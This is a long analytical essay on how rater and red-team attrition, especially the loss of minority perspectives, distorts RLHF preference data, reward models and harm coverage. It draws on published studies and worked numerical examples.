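The audit can't show how often papers report departures, because none of its 26 categories covers who left, when or why. The closest category is whether a project filtered its annotations afterwards, and a "yes" can mean that it dropped a person or only some items.

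Even studies that follow annotators over time can fail to record the backgrounds of those who leave. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) used seven internal annotators and 40 from an outside company. It collected demographic details only after all three main tasks, and only some of the outside annotators answered. If an annotator had left early, the survey could not have linked the departure to their background.

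No known public dataset records both when raters left a pool and how they had judged outputs. The Mechanical Turk survey by Difallah and colleagues shows when people stopped responding but not how they judged AI outputs, while preference datasets often record judgments but not when raters left.

Vendors probably have most of the missing data in their payment, login and scoring records. They would need to add a few items that every rater answers on joining, so that researchers could identify raters' perspectives without asking about politics or religion. They would also need to log when they offer each rater work, to distinguish raters who have quit from those waiting for a task.

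## Whether red teams are more exposed than rater pools

Red teams are small, so they are probably more likely than rater pools to lose a perspective entirely. It is harder to say whether they are also more prone to a cascade. The fastest cascade in the earlier examples came from agreement scores, which matter less for red teams. A red teamer's job is to find what colleagues have missed, so a company has little reason to dismiss one for disagreeing with the rest. But red teamers often work closely together on distressing material, and both the closeness and the distress could affect who leaves.

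### Small teams

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Thirteen gave their team's size, and eleven of those put it between 4 and 15 people. If 20% of members hold a minority perspective, that is two people in a team of ten and about 280 in a pool the size of GlobalLogic's, with about 1,400 raters.

Suppose each of these people has the 8% monthly chance of leaving from the earlier examples, and nobody replaces them. After a year, there is a 40% chance that both minority members of the red team have gone, while the large pool still has about 100 of its 280. Neither figure assumes that one departure leads to another.

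A cascade would also start more easily in a small team if minority members become more likely to leave as their share falls. When one of the two minority members leaves, the minority share drops from 20% to 11%. Under the invented rule from earlier, the other person's monthly chance of leaving would jump from 8% to 14%. The large pool would have to lose 140 minority raters for its share to fall by the same amount.

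Companies also recruit some red teamers for their background. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes one such group. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI sought help from more than 50 experts, mostly in cybersecurity and in trust and safety, which deals with abuse on online platforms (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). A team may have only one person with a given background, so a single resignation can leave that background unrepresented. But the company knows what it has lost and can look for a similar replacement, which works much like a quota. A vendor may never have recorded that a rater held a minority perspective, and could lose that perspective without noticing.

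### Colleagues and contracts

The red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed often planned their tests together. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, so team members relied on each other or kept quiet. They would presumably notice when a colleague left, while many people on Mechanical Turk would not. But close colleagues can also help people stay. In *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), one worker said group therapy was useful because many of the others were having similar experiences.

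Not every red teamer has colleagues like these. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, point out that many work remotely or outside any organized team. Non-disclosure agreements also limit what they can discuss, although Pendse and colleagues think the agreements may not cover how the work made someone feel.

Some red teamers also face pressure from the developers whose systems they test. On one project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red teamers worked against 17 senior engineers on the defending side. In another case, the whole red team were part-time interns. One man recalled his boss hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. Such pressure might make anyone want to leave, whatever their perspective, and raters don't usually face it.

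Red teaming varies too much in length for a simple comparison with rating. More than half of the people in these interviews had been red teaming for less than a year, but the field is so new that this is weak evidence about turnover. Over 2,000 volunteers tested models at a single event at the hacker conference DEFCON in 2023, while 78% of the 67 workers in Zhang and colleagues' *AURA* survey were full-time employees. As with raters, a cascade driven by isolation has more time to develop in a longer job.

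### How distressing the work is

Red teamers may spend fewer hours with harmful material than other people who handle it. In the *AURA* survey of content moderators, data labelers and red teamers, the red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, whereas 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours. But the survey included only nine red teamers, and four of them also moderated content and labeled data.

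Raters can see the same kinds of material as red teamers. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers increasingly do high-risk annotation and moderation, often with little or no warning. A rater on a safety project may therefore see more disturbing content than a red teamer who tests a shopping assistant.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming is different because testers have to cause the harmful output. Testers may play a malicious person, provoke the model, document its output and then start again. This can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues rely mostly on similar experiences in other professions, such as those of actors who start to confuse a character's thoughts with their own. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress while giving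 electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real.

They add no new measurements of red teamers, and they acknowledge that participants in an early Anthropic project felt positive about the task. Zhang and colleagues did find some moral injury in their interviews. The better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making the model produce something harmful. If that also makes them more likely to quit, a team would tend to lose its most effective testers first.

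The best measurements come from content moderators, who decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content, about the same as a red teamer who spreads 15 hours of work over five days.

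In a second study, Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 US moderators with 26 data labelers and technology support workers. The two groups did not differ significantly on the PTSD and depression questionnaires, but they differed more in clinical interviews. On a PTSD scale from 0 to 80, the moderators averaged 5.6 and the others 0.04, though only one moderator met the criteria for a current diagnosis. They report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this figure is based on three moderators with a disorder and nobody in the other group.

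How many hours a day people spent on distressing content did not significantly predict their symptoms. Most spent about four hours or less, so there was too little variation to detect an effect easily. In both samples, people who thought their workplace cared less about wellness were more depressed. But when the researchers followed up the US sample after three months, workplace conditions at the start did not predict later symptoms.

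Gauthier and colleagues say that their findings are not causal. They did not assess anyone before the job began, so people who already had symptoms may have been more likely to take it. Participants also had to have done the work for at least three months, which excludes anyone who quit sooner because of it. The work's true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

There is much less evidence about red teamers. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on how the work affects them. They also warn that a red-teaming event wasn't necessarily safe just because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people may avoid therapy because of stigma or not know it is available.

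### Testing for abuse against one's own group

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who often face prejudice for not having studied in Seoul. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Their distress and negative feelings both showed large increases (Cohen's d of about 1 for each). Their regard for their group fell, but their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions.

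Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. Many felt proud of their successes or believed they were protecting others like them. One participant said belonging to the group made the task more absorbing. Distress is therefore a poor predictor of who will quit, at least after one session.

The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that the work is harder on people when the abuse targets their own group. The researchers also turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted more strongly. A better test would randomly assign people to look for abuse against their own group or another one, then record who accepts further work.

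Workers and researchers have raised this concern. A red teamer in the *AURA* interviews wanted everyone represented on the team but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. Gillespie and colleagues ask whether companies rely unfairly on their minority employees for red teaming.

If companies do assign the work this way, departures could cause a cascade by increasing the workload of the testers who remain. Suppose a company needs 12 hours a week of testing for abuse against one group and gives all of it to members of that group. Six testers would do two hours each, four would do three, two would do six, and the last one left would do all 12. Each departure adds more to the remaining testers' hours than the one before. This could cause a cascade even if nobody minds being in the minority. Gauthier and colleagues' finding on hours is some evidence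 against it, but few of their moderators worked days long enough to test the effect of a load that rises this steeply.

In an interview by Ren and colleagues, a woman described a team that checked for AI-generated pornography and was at first mostly male. Men who felt uncomfortable left or moved to other tasks. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit, and women gradually took over all of this work. This is one person's account, and it describes distressing work shifting from one group to another, not a chain of resignations.

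No known study measures turnover among red teamers or compares turnover between those who test for abuse against their own group and those who don't.

### When distress changes judgments first

People may also change how they judge while still in the job. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose raters normally choose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time, and strain raises that to 65%. If 20% of the labels come from strained raters, the overall rate rises to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift, because it always goes in the same direction.

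Training can then enlarge the effect. In the paper's simplified model, the odds that the trained model gives the comforting answer, relative to the other one, rise by a factor of

e^(0.12 / λ),

where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the new model close to its earlier version. If λ is 1, the odds rise by 13%. If it is 0.1, they more than triple.

Agreement scores may not reveal any of this, since raters who share the same conditions could all shift together. This remains a hypothesis, because the evidence of strain comes mainly from moderation and safety labeling, and nobody has shown that strain changed any preference labels. Workers might carry strain from one kind of task to another. In the *AURA* survey, 25 of the 67 respondents did at least two of moderation, labeling and red teaming.

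Something similar could hide faults from a red team even when all the right people are still on it. One worker in the *AURA* interviews said that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgment. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants made themselves classify a response as safe if it backed up a stereotype with data or argument, even though it made them uncomfortable.

### What each departure costs in coverage

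Suppose each minority tester has a 20% chance of finding a particular harm, independently of the others, and nobody else on the team would recognize it. If there are n minority testers, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Minority testers | Chance of finding the harm | Cost of the next departure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 7 |
| 5 | 67% | 8 |
| 4 | 59% | 10 |
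| 3 | 49% | 13 |
| 2 | 36% | 16 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 0% | – |

Each departure lowers a red team's chance of finding a harm by more than the one before, even if it makes nobody else more likely to leave. If all 20 members of a team could recognize a harm and each had a 20% chance of finding it, losing one would lower the team's chance by only 0.3 percentage points.

The pattern changes if the minority testers tend to think of the same tests. In the extreme case, any one of six testers would find everything the six find together. Their coverage then stays the same until the sixth tester leaves, when all of it is lost.

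A company could also keep coverage up by giving the remaining testers more work. If two people take over the tests of the four who left, and their extra hours are as productive as before, the chance of finding the harm stays at 74%, but each of them now does three times as much testing. The company's results would look unchanged, so if either of them then left, the drop in coverage would seem sudden.

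### Would the rest of the team notice?

The table's figures hold only if the other testers would miss the harm. Suppose the team also has 14 majority testers, each with a 2% chance of finding it. Coverage then falls from 80% to 25% as the six minority testers leave, instead of from 74% to zero. If each majority tester has a 5% chance, it falls from 87% to 51%. A large team can therefore make up for much of the loss even if each remaining member is unlikely to spot the harm.

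Research on the make-up of red teams gives some evidence that outsiders miss harms. *STAR* (2024) notes that most red teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and argues that this can leave risks to other groups undetected. Kim and colleagues report that red teamers who were assigned stereotypes about their own group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This shows a difference in how seriously people take a harm once they have seen it, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have failed to find it.

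Kim and colleagues also cite a case in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Participants in their own study believed that someone without experience of the stereotype couldn't have asked such deep questions. Nobody without that experience attempted the task, so there is no way to check this belief.

Similarly, Gillespie and colleagues write that social media platforms that at first relied on their own employees to judge content often underestimated harms to women and to racial and sexual minorities.

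None of this research estimates how many harms a team would miss if particular members left. A company could roughly estimate this from its own records by counting, for each tester, the harms that nobody else reported. The count would overstate the loss if testers stopped looking for a harm once a colleague had found it.

Some red teams make little use of their members' perspectives. One expert who tested a government chatbot told Ren and colleagues that the team worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the system would reproduce them. Almost anyone could run such tests, so replacing a minority tester with a majority one would hardly change the results, and either tester would miss harms that weren't on the list.

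## What a shrinking minority does to preference data

When a red team loses a tester, some harms may go unreported. Losing a minority rater leaves no such gap, because other people label the same items and the vendor delivers as many labels as before. The loss changes only how often each kind of answer is preferred.

Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B. Among majority raters, 80% choose A, while only 10% of minority raters do. If m is the minority share, A wins this fraction of comparisons:

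0.8 × (1 − m) + 0.1 × m = 0.8 − 0.7m.

A therefore wins 59% of the time when the minority share is 30%, and 80% once the minority has gone.

### A smaller minority looks like a stronger preference

A reward model has to turn these win rates into scores. It usually does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

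Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and as the gap in reward grows, the higher-reward answer wins more often. If answer A wins a fraction p of its comparisons with answer B, the reward gap that fits the data is ln(p / (1 − p)).

The last column of the table uses the simplified model of training from the discussion of strained raters. Training there multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Here λ is 0.2, and the model being trained gave A and B equally often before training.

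| Minority share | A wins | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 0.36 | 14% |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.7% |
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.1% |

The reward gap in this example nearly quadruples only because fewer raters who prefer B remain, not because anyone changed their mind. A pool with no minority, in which every rater chooses A 73% of the time, would also produce a 73% win rate, and a Bradley–Terry model would give both pools the same gap.

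Training then exaggerates the difference. At a 30% share, the minority's preferred answer appears in only 14% of responses, and at 10% it almost never appears. With a weaker penalty, it would be rare even at a 30% share, so further attrition would reduce its frequency by less.

The usual measures of data quality would improve. As the minority share fell from 30% to zero, two randomly chosen raters would go from agreeing on this item 52% of the time to 68%, and a reward model that always predicts A would go from being right 59% of the time to 80%. A company watching these figures could conclude that its raters had become more careful.

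### Why a vote of three magnifies the loss

Some projects collect several ratings of each item and keep only the majority's choice. If a vendor picks three raters at random from a large pool, the chance that at least two belong to the minority is

3m² − 2m³.

When m is small, this is close to 3m², so halving the minority's share cuts the number of panels the minority controls to roughly a quarter.

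| Minority share | Panels with a minority majority | A wins, single ratings | A wins, votes of three | Reward gap with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 59% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 66% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 73% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 90% | 2.15 |

A dissenting label always affects an average, but it affects the outcome of a vote only if a second person on the panel agrees. Each minority rater therefore depends on others for their labels to count, and when one leaves, the labels of those who remain are less likely to change the result.

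The early departures reduce the minority's control of panels the most. When its share falls from 30% to 20%, the minority loses control of 11 panels in every hundred, compared with fewer than three when its share falls from 10% to zero. This is the opposite of the red-team example, in which coverage fell most when the last tester left.

Larger panels make the problem worse. With five raters, the minority controls 16% of panels at a 30% share and less than 1% at a 10% share. Spreading minority raters evenly doesn't help either. If they make up a third of the pool and the vendor puts exactly one on each three-rater panel, they never control any, whereas they would control 26% under random assignment.

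Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, note that major public preference datasets use either one rater per item or a single consensus label. They also cite an analysis of HelpSteer2 and another preference dataset that found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed less than a quarter of it to pure error. If so, people really differ on more than a fifth of the examples, and a vote would hide this. Filtering labels for agreement, as in HelpSteer2, removes more of this information.

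### What the reward model doesn't know about raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of what happens when a reward model learns from people who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, because developers train one model on everyone's labels together.

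They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, so real reward models will match this ranking only approximately.

With more than two answers, this rule can give a minority more influence than a head-to-head vote would. Suppose a chatbot can reply to a grieving person in a secular, neutral or religious way. The majority prefers the secular reply, then the neutral one, then the religious one. The minority prefers the neutral reply, then the religious one, then the secular one.

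| Reply | Borda count, 40% minority | Borda count, 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | 60% | 70% |
| Neutral | 70% | 65% |
| Religious | 20% | 15% |

The secular reply would beat either of the others in a direct vote in both pools. But the reward model ranks the neutral reply first when the minority share is above one third. So if a few minority raters leave, the company can end up training its model to give a different answer, even though there are no more majority raters than before.

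The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 40% case, the majority could get the secular reply ranked first by pretending to like the neutral one least. Most paid raters probably don't plan to do this, and few would know how the company uses their answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves its answers for most users, but the low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

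The comparisons record which answer each user preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and takes 1 point from everyone else. If 20% of users have low incomes, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points per user on average, yet the answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons. If their share falls to 5%, the reward gap grows but the ranking stays the same, because that answer was already losing.

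A system trained on average point ratings would instead favor mentioning the grant when the minority's share was 20%, and would stop once that share fell below about 9%. Recording the strength of preferences therefore protects a small minority that cares a lot, but that protection can end if enough of them leave.

Some disagreement doesn't cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every answer, the standard method ranks answers by their average value. In that case, no group consistently favors one kind of answer, and losing raters would mainly make the estimates noisier.

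One of their experiments shows what can happen when a reward model is trained without one kind of judgment. They used a dataset in which raters had compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested how often each model scored the response to a jailbreak prompt above a safe response.

| Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
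|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

Without the harmlessness labels, the reward model scored the unsafe response higher about twice as often, while its accuracy on helpfulness improved slightly. The two sets of labels came from different instructions rather than from people with different values. The result is still relevant to attrition because it shows that removing a set of labels can do serious damage that a test based on the remaining labels would miss.

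### Do groups of raters really differ?

These examples matter only if real groups disagree. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of judgments of the same material. For the more detailed of their two datasets, 123 raters in the US each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

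After removing 19 raters for poor work, the researchers compared agreement within each racial or ethnic group. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability. The share of raters who chose the most popular answer, another measure of agreement, was highest among white raters and lowest among multiracial raters.

A group whose members agree with each other will tend to vote as a bloc, so its departure could change many results in the same direction. But agreement within a group doesn't measure how far its average judgment is from everyone else's, since two groups could each have strong internal agreement and hold the same views.

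Aroyo and colleagues also summarize a more direct comparison by Goyal and colleagues (2022). Raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters who identified as neither, and such differences can affect how well models trained on the ratings perform.

In DICES, a trust and safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe in 30% of all cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. If a company lost its safety experts and relied on a crowd like this one, it would accept many conversations that the experts would have flagged. The experts write guidelines for raters, so they were probably applying the company's standard more closely than the crowd was. The researchers had also picked conversations likely to cause trouble, so the gap would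 be smaller in ordinary use.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, come closest to testing what happens when only some people give feedback. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers from 1 to 100. In one analysis, they simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone, based on the group's average ratings. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from nationally representative samples, as well as groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. They repeated the draws many times and measured how well the chosen model suited various parts of the population.

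Smaller groups, even those drawn from the whole population, were more likely to choose a model that people rated worse. Attrition that is equal across groups can therefore harm the feedback too. In the US data, groups of 100 men chose models that were worse for the population than those chosen by representative groups of 100. More generally, when only one kind of person chose, everyone else tended to be worse off.

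Groups of 100 white people seemed to make slightly better choices for the US population as a whole than representative groups did, but those choices left non-white people worse off. A company that measured only average satisfaction would see an improvement after its non-white raters had left, and would miss the loss to non-white people.

These groups chose among finished models, whereas a company that trains a model on its raters' labels can change it in much smaller steps. The differences also reflect more than who was rating. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings changed with the topic of conversation, and that samples of 100 people produced a lot of noise. One model moved up seven places among participants in Africa and another moved down seven in Asia, but chance may explain part of these shifts.

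When raters write their own prompts and a group of them leaves, the data can lose that group's questions as well as its judgments. In PRISM, women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. If older raters left, the reward model would be trained on fewer conversations about elections, and older people would have judged fewer of those conversations.

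### Who drops out of preference datasets

PRISM had two stages, so it can serve as a small test of selective attrition. All 1,500 participants completed a survey about themselves, and 1,396 went on to talk with models. The other 104 were 7% of the sample. If a minority made up 20% of the original participants and, in the worst case, all 104 came from it, its share would fall to 14%. The survey answers are public, so others can compare the people who stopped with those who continued.

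Quality control removed 15% of the raters in DICES, and it affected some groups much more than others. The published totals imply that it removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The researchers looked mainly for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. With so few people, the differences may be partly due to chance, but even a sensible check can change who is in a pool. The removals couldn't have set off a cascade because they all took place after the work was finished.

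Zhang and colleagues, who ran the survey of values in five countries, also built a preference dataset called Community Alignment. Its 3,603 raters made 233,319 comparisons in two waves, in April and May 2025 and in September and October. The second wave deliberately recruited people from groups that were underrepresented in the first, so we can't infer from the change between the waves how many of the original raters dropped out.

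Many of the losses came before people labeled anything. The vendor could usually invite a suitable mix of people, but not all of them took part. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call, and some of their work was late or incomplete. In India, 69% of the final raters were men, although the researchers had aimed for an even split. The researchers also removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks.

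Correcting the age imbalance meant setting aside a lot of data. Only about 39 of the 505 French raters were over 55, so the researchers got closer to the right age mix by building a subset of 225 people that kept about as many older raters but left out many of the younger ones.

### When a few people do most of the labeling

A group's share of the labels can differ greatly from its share of the raters. The median rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, but the most active completed 249. PRISM, by contrast, asked everyone for six conversations, and most people completed about that many, so each person had a similar influence.

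Suppose 20 of 100 raters hold a minority perspective and complete 10 conversations each, while the other 80 complete 30 each. The minority supplies 200 of 2,600 conversations, or about 8%. Although nobody has left, the minority's share of the preference data is as small as it would be if more than half of them had left and the rest had completed 30 conversations each.

One very active person can have the opposite effect. In a pool of 100 with five minority raters, suppose everyone completes 26 conversations except one minority rater, who completes 249. The minority then supplies 12.5% of the conversations, and 71% of those come from one person. If that person leaves before starting, the minority's share of the data drops to 4%, although the company's records would show the loss of only one rater in 100.

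This dependence is probably common in open-ended crowdwork, such as Hata and colleagues' image-labeling project, where a fifth of the workers did most of the tasks. The work was spread more evenly in Community Alignment, whose raters made a mean of 65 comparisons and a median of 67, so a few very active people don't dominate the whole dataset. They could still dominate the labels from a small group within it.

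### Evidence that composition matters less

Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted which topics people raised. Only 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, though chance would have produced about 1%. People from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants wrote the prompts in one cluster asking whether God exists.

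A pool could therefore lose many members of a demographic group without losing their perspective, because others in the pool share it. But this evidence is about groups defined by identity. Zhang and colleagues found a range of values within each country, and losing everyone at one end of that range could still change the data.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small language models judge harmful content, then examined the cases where a model chose a label that no human rater had given. They used the model's uncertainty in those cases to build a profile that they could compare with each rater's. The largest group of raters, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, was usually the least similar to the models.

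Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more raters from a group isn't enough to align models with it. They suspect the cause is the text companies first train their models on. If so, a more diverse rater pool would do little unless companies also changed that training or how they adapt the models afterwards.

The study can't settle this, because the models were not trained on these raters' labels, so the number of raters in a group could not have influenced them. The difference is also small. About 22% of the young Sub-Saharan African men were among the quarter of raters closest to the models, compared with the 25% we would expect if group membership made no difference, a shortfall of about six people. When the researchers built the profiles from the dataset these raters had labeled, the least similar group varied from model to model.

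A stronger reason for doubt is that raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to everyday prompts in the usual way, and on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values, such as religion and family ties. In the other 85%, a traditional rater had no such answer to choose, so losing that rater would not remove a vote for one.

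They also tested what would happen if every label favored traditional values. An AI judge always picked the more traditional of the answers in PRISM, and the researchers trained two models on its choices with Direct Preference Optimization. The judge rated the new models more traditional than the originals in only 53% and 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The labels had little effect, even though they all favored the same side, because the answers were too similar.

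The results changed when the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the trained models beat the originals in 81% and 82% of comparisons. So who does the rating matters more when raters choose between answers that really differ. A company that adopts this method to serve minorities better will also lose more if its minority raters leave.

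### Labels that don't express a preference

Some labels may not reflect anyone's perspective. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

They judged that 25 of these cases were non-attitudes, meaning the person probably had no real opinion. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on what they noticed. Only one case looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

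These proportions describe cases chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all preference labels are empty. They suggest that some departures change the data less than the number of lost labels implies. If a fifth of everyone's labels were coin flips, losing the minority in the opening example would raise A's win rate by 17 percentage points instead of 21.

Random answers can also make a group look as if it has its own perspective. Suppose 30% of raters choose between A and B at random, and the rest choose A 80% of the time. A wins 71% of comparisons while the random raters are present and 80% after they leave. The result shifts in the same direction as when a real minority leaves, but the company has lost no information about what people value.

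Ghafouri and colleagues found little connection between inconsistency and demographic or ideological traits, so there is no reason to assume that minority raters' labels are less meaningful than other people's. But in a dataset about harmful requests, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points lower than the other half's. Losing these less consistent raters would raise the pool's average harm score, whether or not their individual answers expressed stable views.

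### When a loss changes which answer wins

When raters compare answers A and B, losing minority raters changes A's win rate by the drop in the minority's share of labels multiplied by the difference in how often the two groups prefer A. A large group can therefore leave without changing the win rate if it agrees with everyone else, as it might on an arithmetic question. The table shows the effect of losing a minority that supplied 30% of labels.

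| Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | A wins before | A wins after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | No change |
| 80% | 10% | 59% | 80% | Same winner, larger gap |
| 60% | 10% | 45% | 60% | The winner changes |
| 50% | 10% | 38% | 50% | The preference for B disappears |

If a is the fraction of the majority that chooses A and b the fraction of the minority, B wins only while the minority's share of labels is above

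(a − 0.5) / (a − b).

The minority in these examples would need 43% of the labels to change the result when 80% of the majority prefers A, but only 11% when 55% does. Small minorities therefore have the most influence over the winner on items where everyone else is nearly evenly divided, and those are the items where a few departures can reverse the outcome.

### How much a cascade would add

The earlier pool of 100 raters started with 20 who held the minority perspective. In the opening example, 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority choose A. The next table applies those rates to the raters who remain after 18 months.

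| How people left | Minority share | A wins, single ratings | A wins, votes of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the same rate | 20% | 66% | 73% |
| Minority at a constant higher rate | 10% | 73% | 82% |
| Reaction as for Black women in the US firm | 8% | 74% | 84% |
| Invented cascade rule | 2% | 79% | 88% |

Even without a cascade, the minority's higher exit rate produces most of the change. The strongest reaction measured in the workplace studies adds only about two percentage points. A company that wants to protect its preference data should therefore care about any difference in exit rates, whether or not one departure leads to another.

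Older labels also reduce the effect. After a year at the constant exit rates, the minority makes up 13% of the raters but has supplied 17% of all the labels collected, if everyone works at the same pace. A company that trains on the whole year's data would lose less of the minority's input, unless it needs fresh comparisons for a new model.

The cascade caused by agreement scores could do much more damage, because in that example the minority's share fell from 30% to less than 3% in three reviews. On an item where the two groups completely disagree, the share of single ratings that favor the minority's answer would fall from 30% to 3%. If three raters vote and the majority decides, the minority's answer would win 0.2% of the time, down from 22%.

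## Whether the loss can be repaired

A company that knows a minority has shrunk can give the remaining members' labels more weight, as pollsters do when too few young people answer a survey. If this works for raters, attrition does much less harm than the falling win rates suggest.

### What weighting can restore

If a minority's share of a pool has fallen from 20% to 5%, the company can restore the original balance by giving each minority label a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and each majority label a weight of 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. In the earlier example, where 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority choose answer A, attrition raises A's win rate from 66% to 76.5%, and the weights bring it back to 66%.

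The cost is precision, because a few people's quirks now count for more. If p is the original share and q the current one, the weighted labels are worth this fraction of the same number of unweighted ones:

1 / (p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q)).

| Current minority share | Weight on each minority label | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 90% |
| 5% | 4 | 68% |
| 2% | 10 | 38% |
| 1% | 20 | 22% |
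| 0% | none possible | – |

If minority raters make up 5% of the pool, the company could make up for the lost precision by buying about 47% more labels. But in a pool of 100, all of the minority's judgments would still come from the same five people, however many labels they supplied. If no minority raters remain, reweighting can't help because the company has no labels from them to weight.

The company must also apply the weights before it combines any votes. If two colleagues outvoted a minority rater and the vendor kept only the result, no minority label remains to be weighted. And the company needs to know who belongs to the minority, which is difficult if the minority's perspective doesn't correspond to a demographic group and the data lack rater IDs.

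### The people who stay may be the wrong ones

Weighting assumes that the people who stay can represent those who left. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) describes this assumption as random dropout within each weighting class, and warns that dropout often depends on things researchers didn't observe.

Agreement filters violate this assumption because they remove the strongest dissenters first. Suppose a pool has 70 majority raters, 15 mild dissenters who disagree with the majority on 20% of items, and 15 firm dissenters who disagree on those items and another 20%. The mild dissenters' expected agreement with a random colleague is 0.83, and the firm dissenters' is 0.69. If the cut-off is 0.70 and each rater's measured agreement equals the expected value, the filter removes all the firm dissenters and keeps all the mild ones.

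The company now sees a minority share of 18% instead of 30%, so it gives each remaining dissenter's labels a weight of 1.7. This restores the original result on items where both firm and mild dissenters disagreed with the majority, but it restores nothing on items where only the firm dissenters disagreed, because the mild ones side with the majority there.

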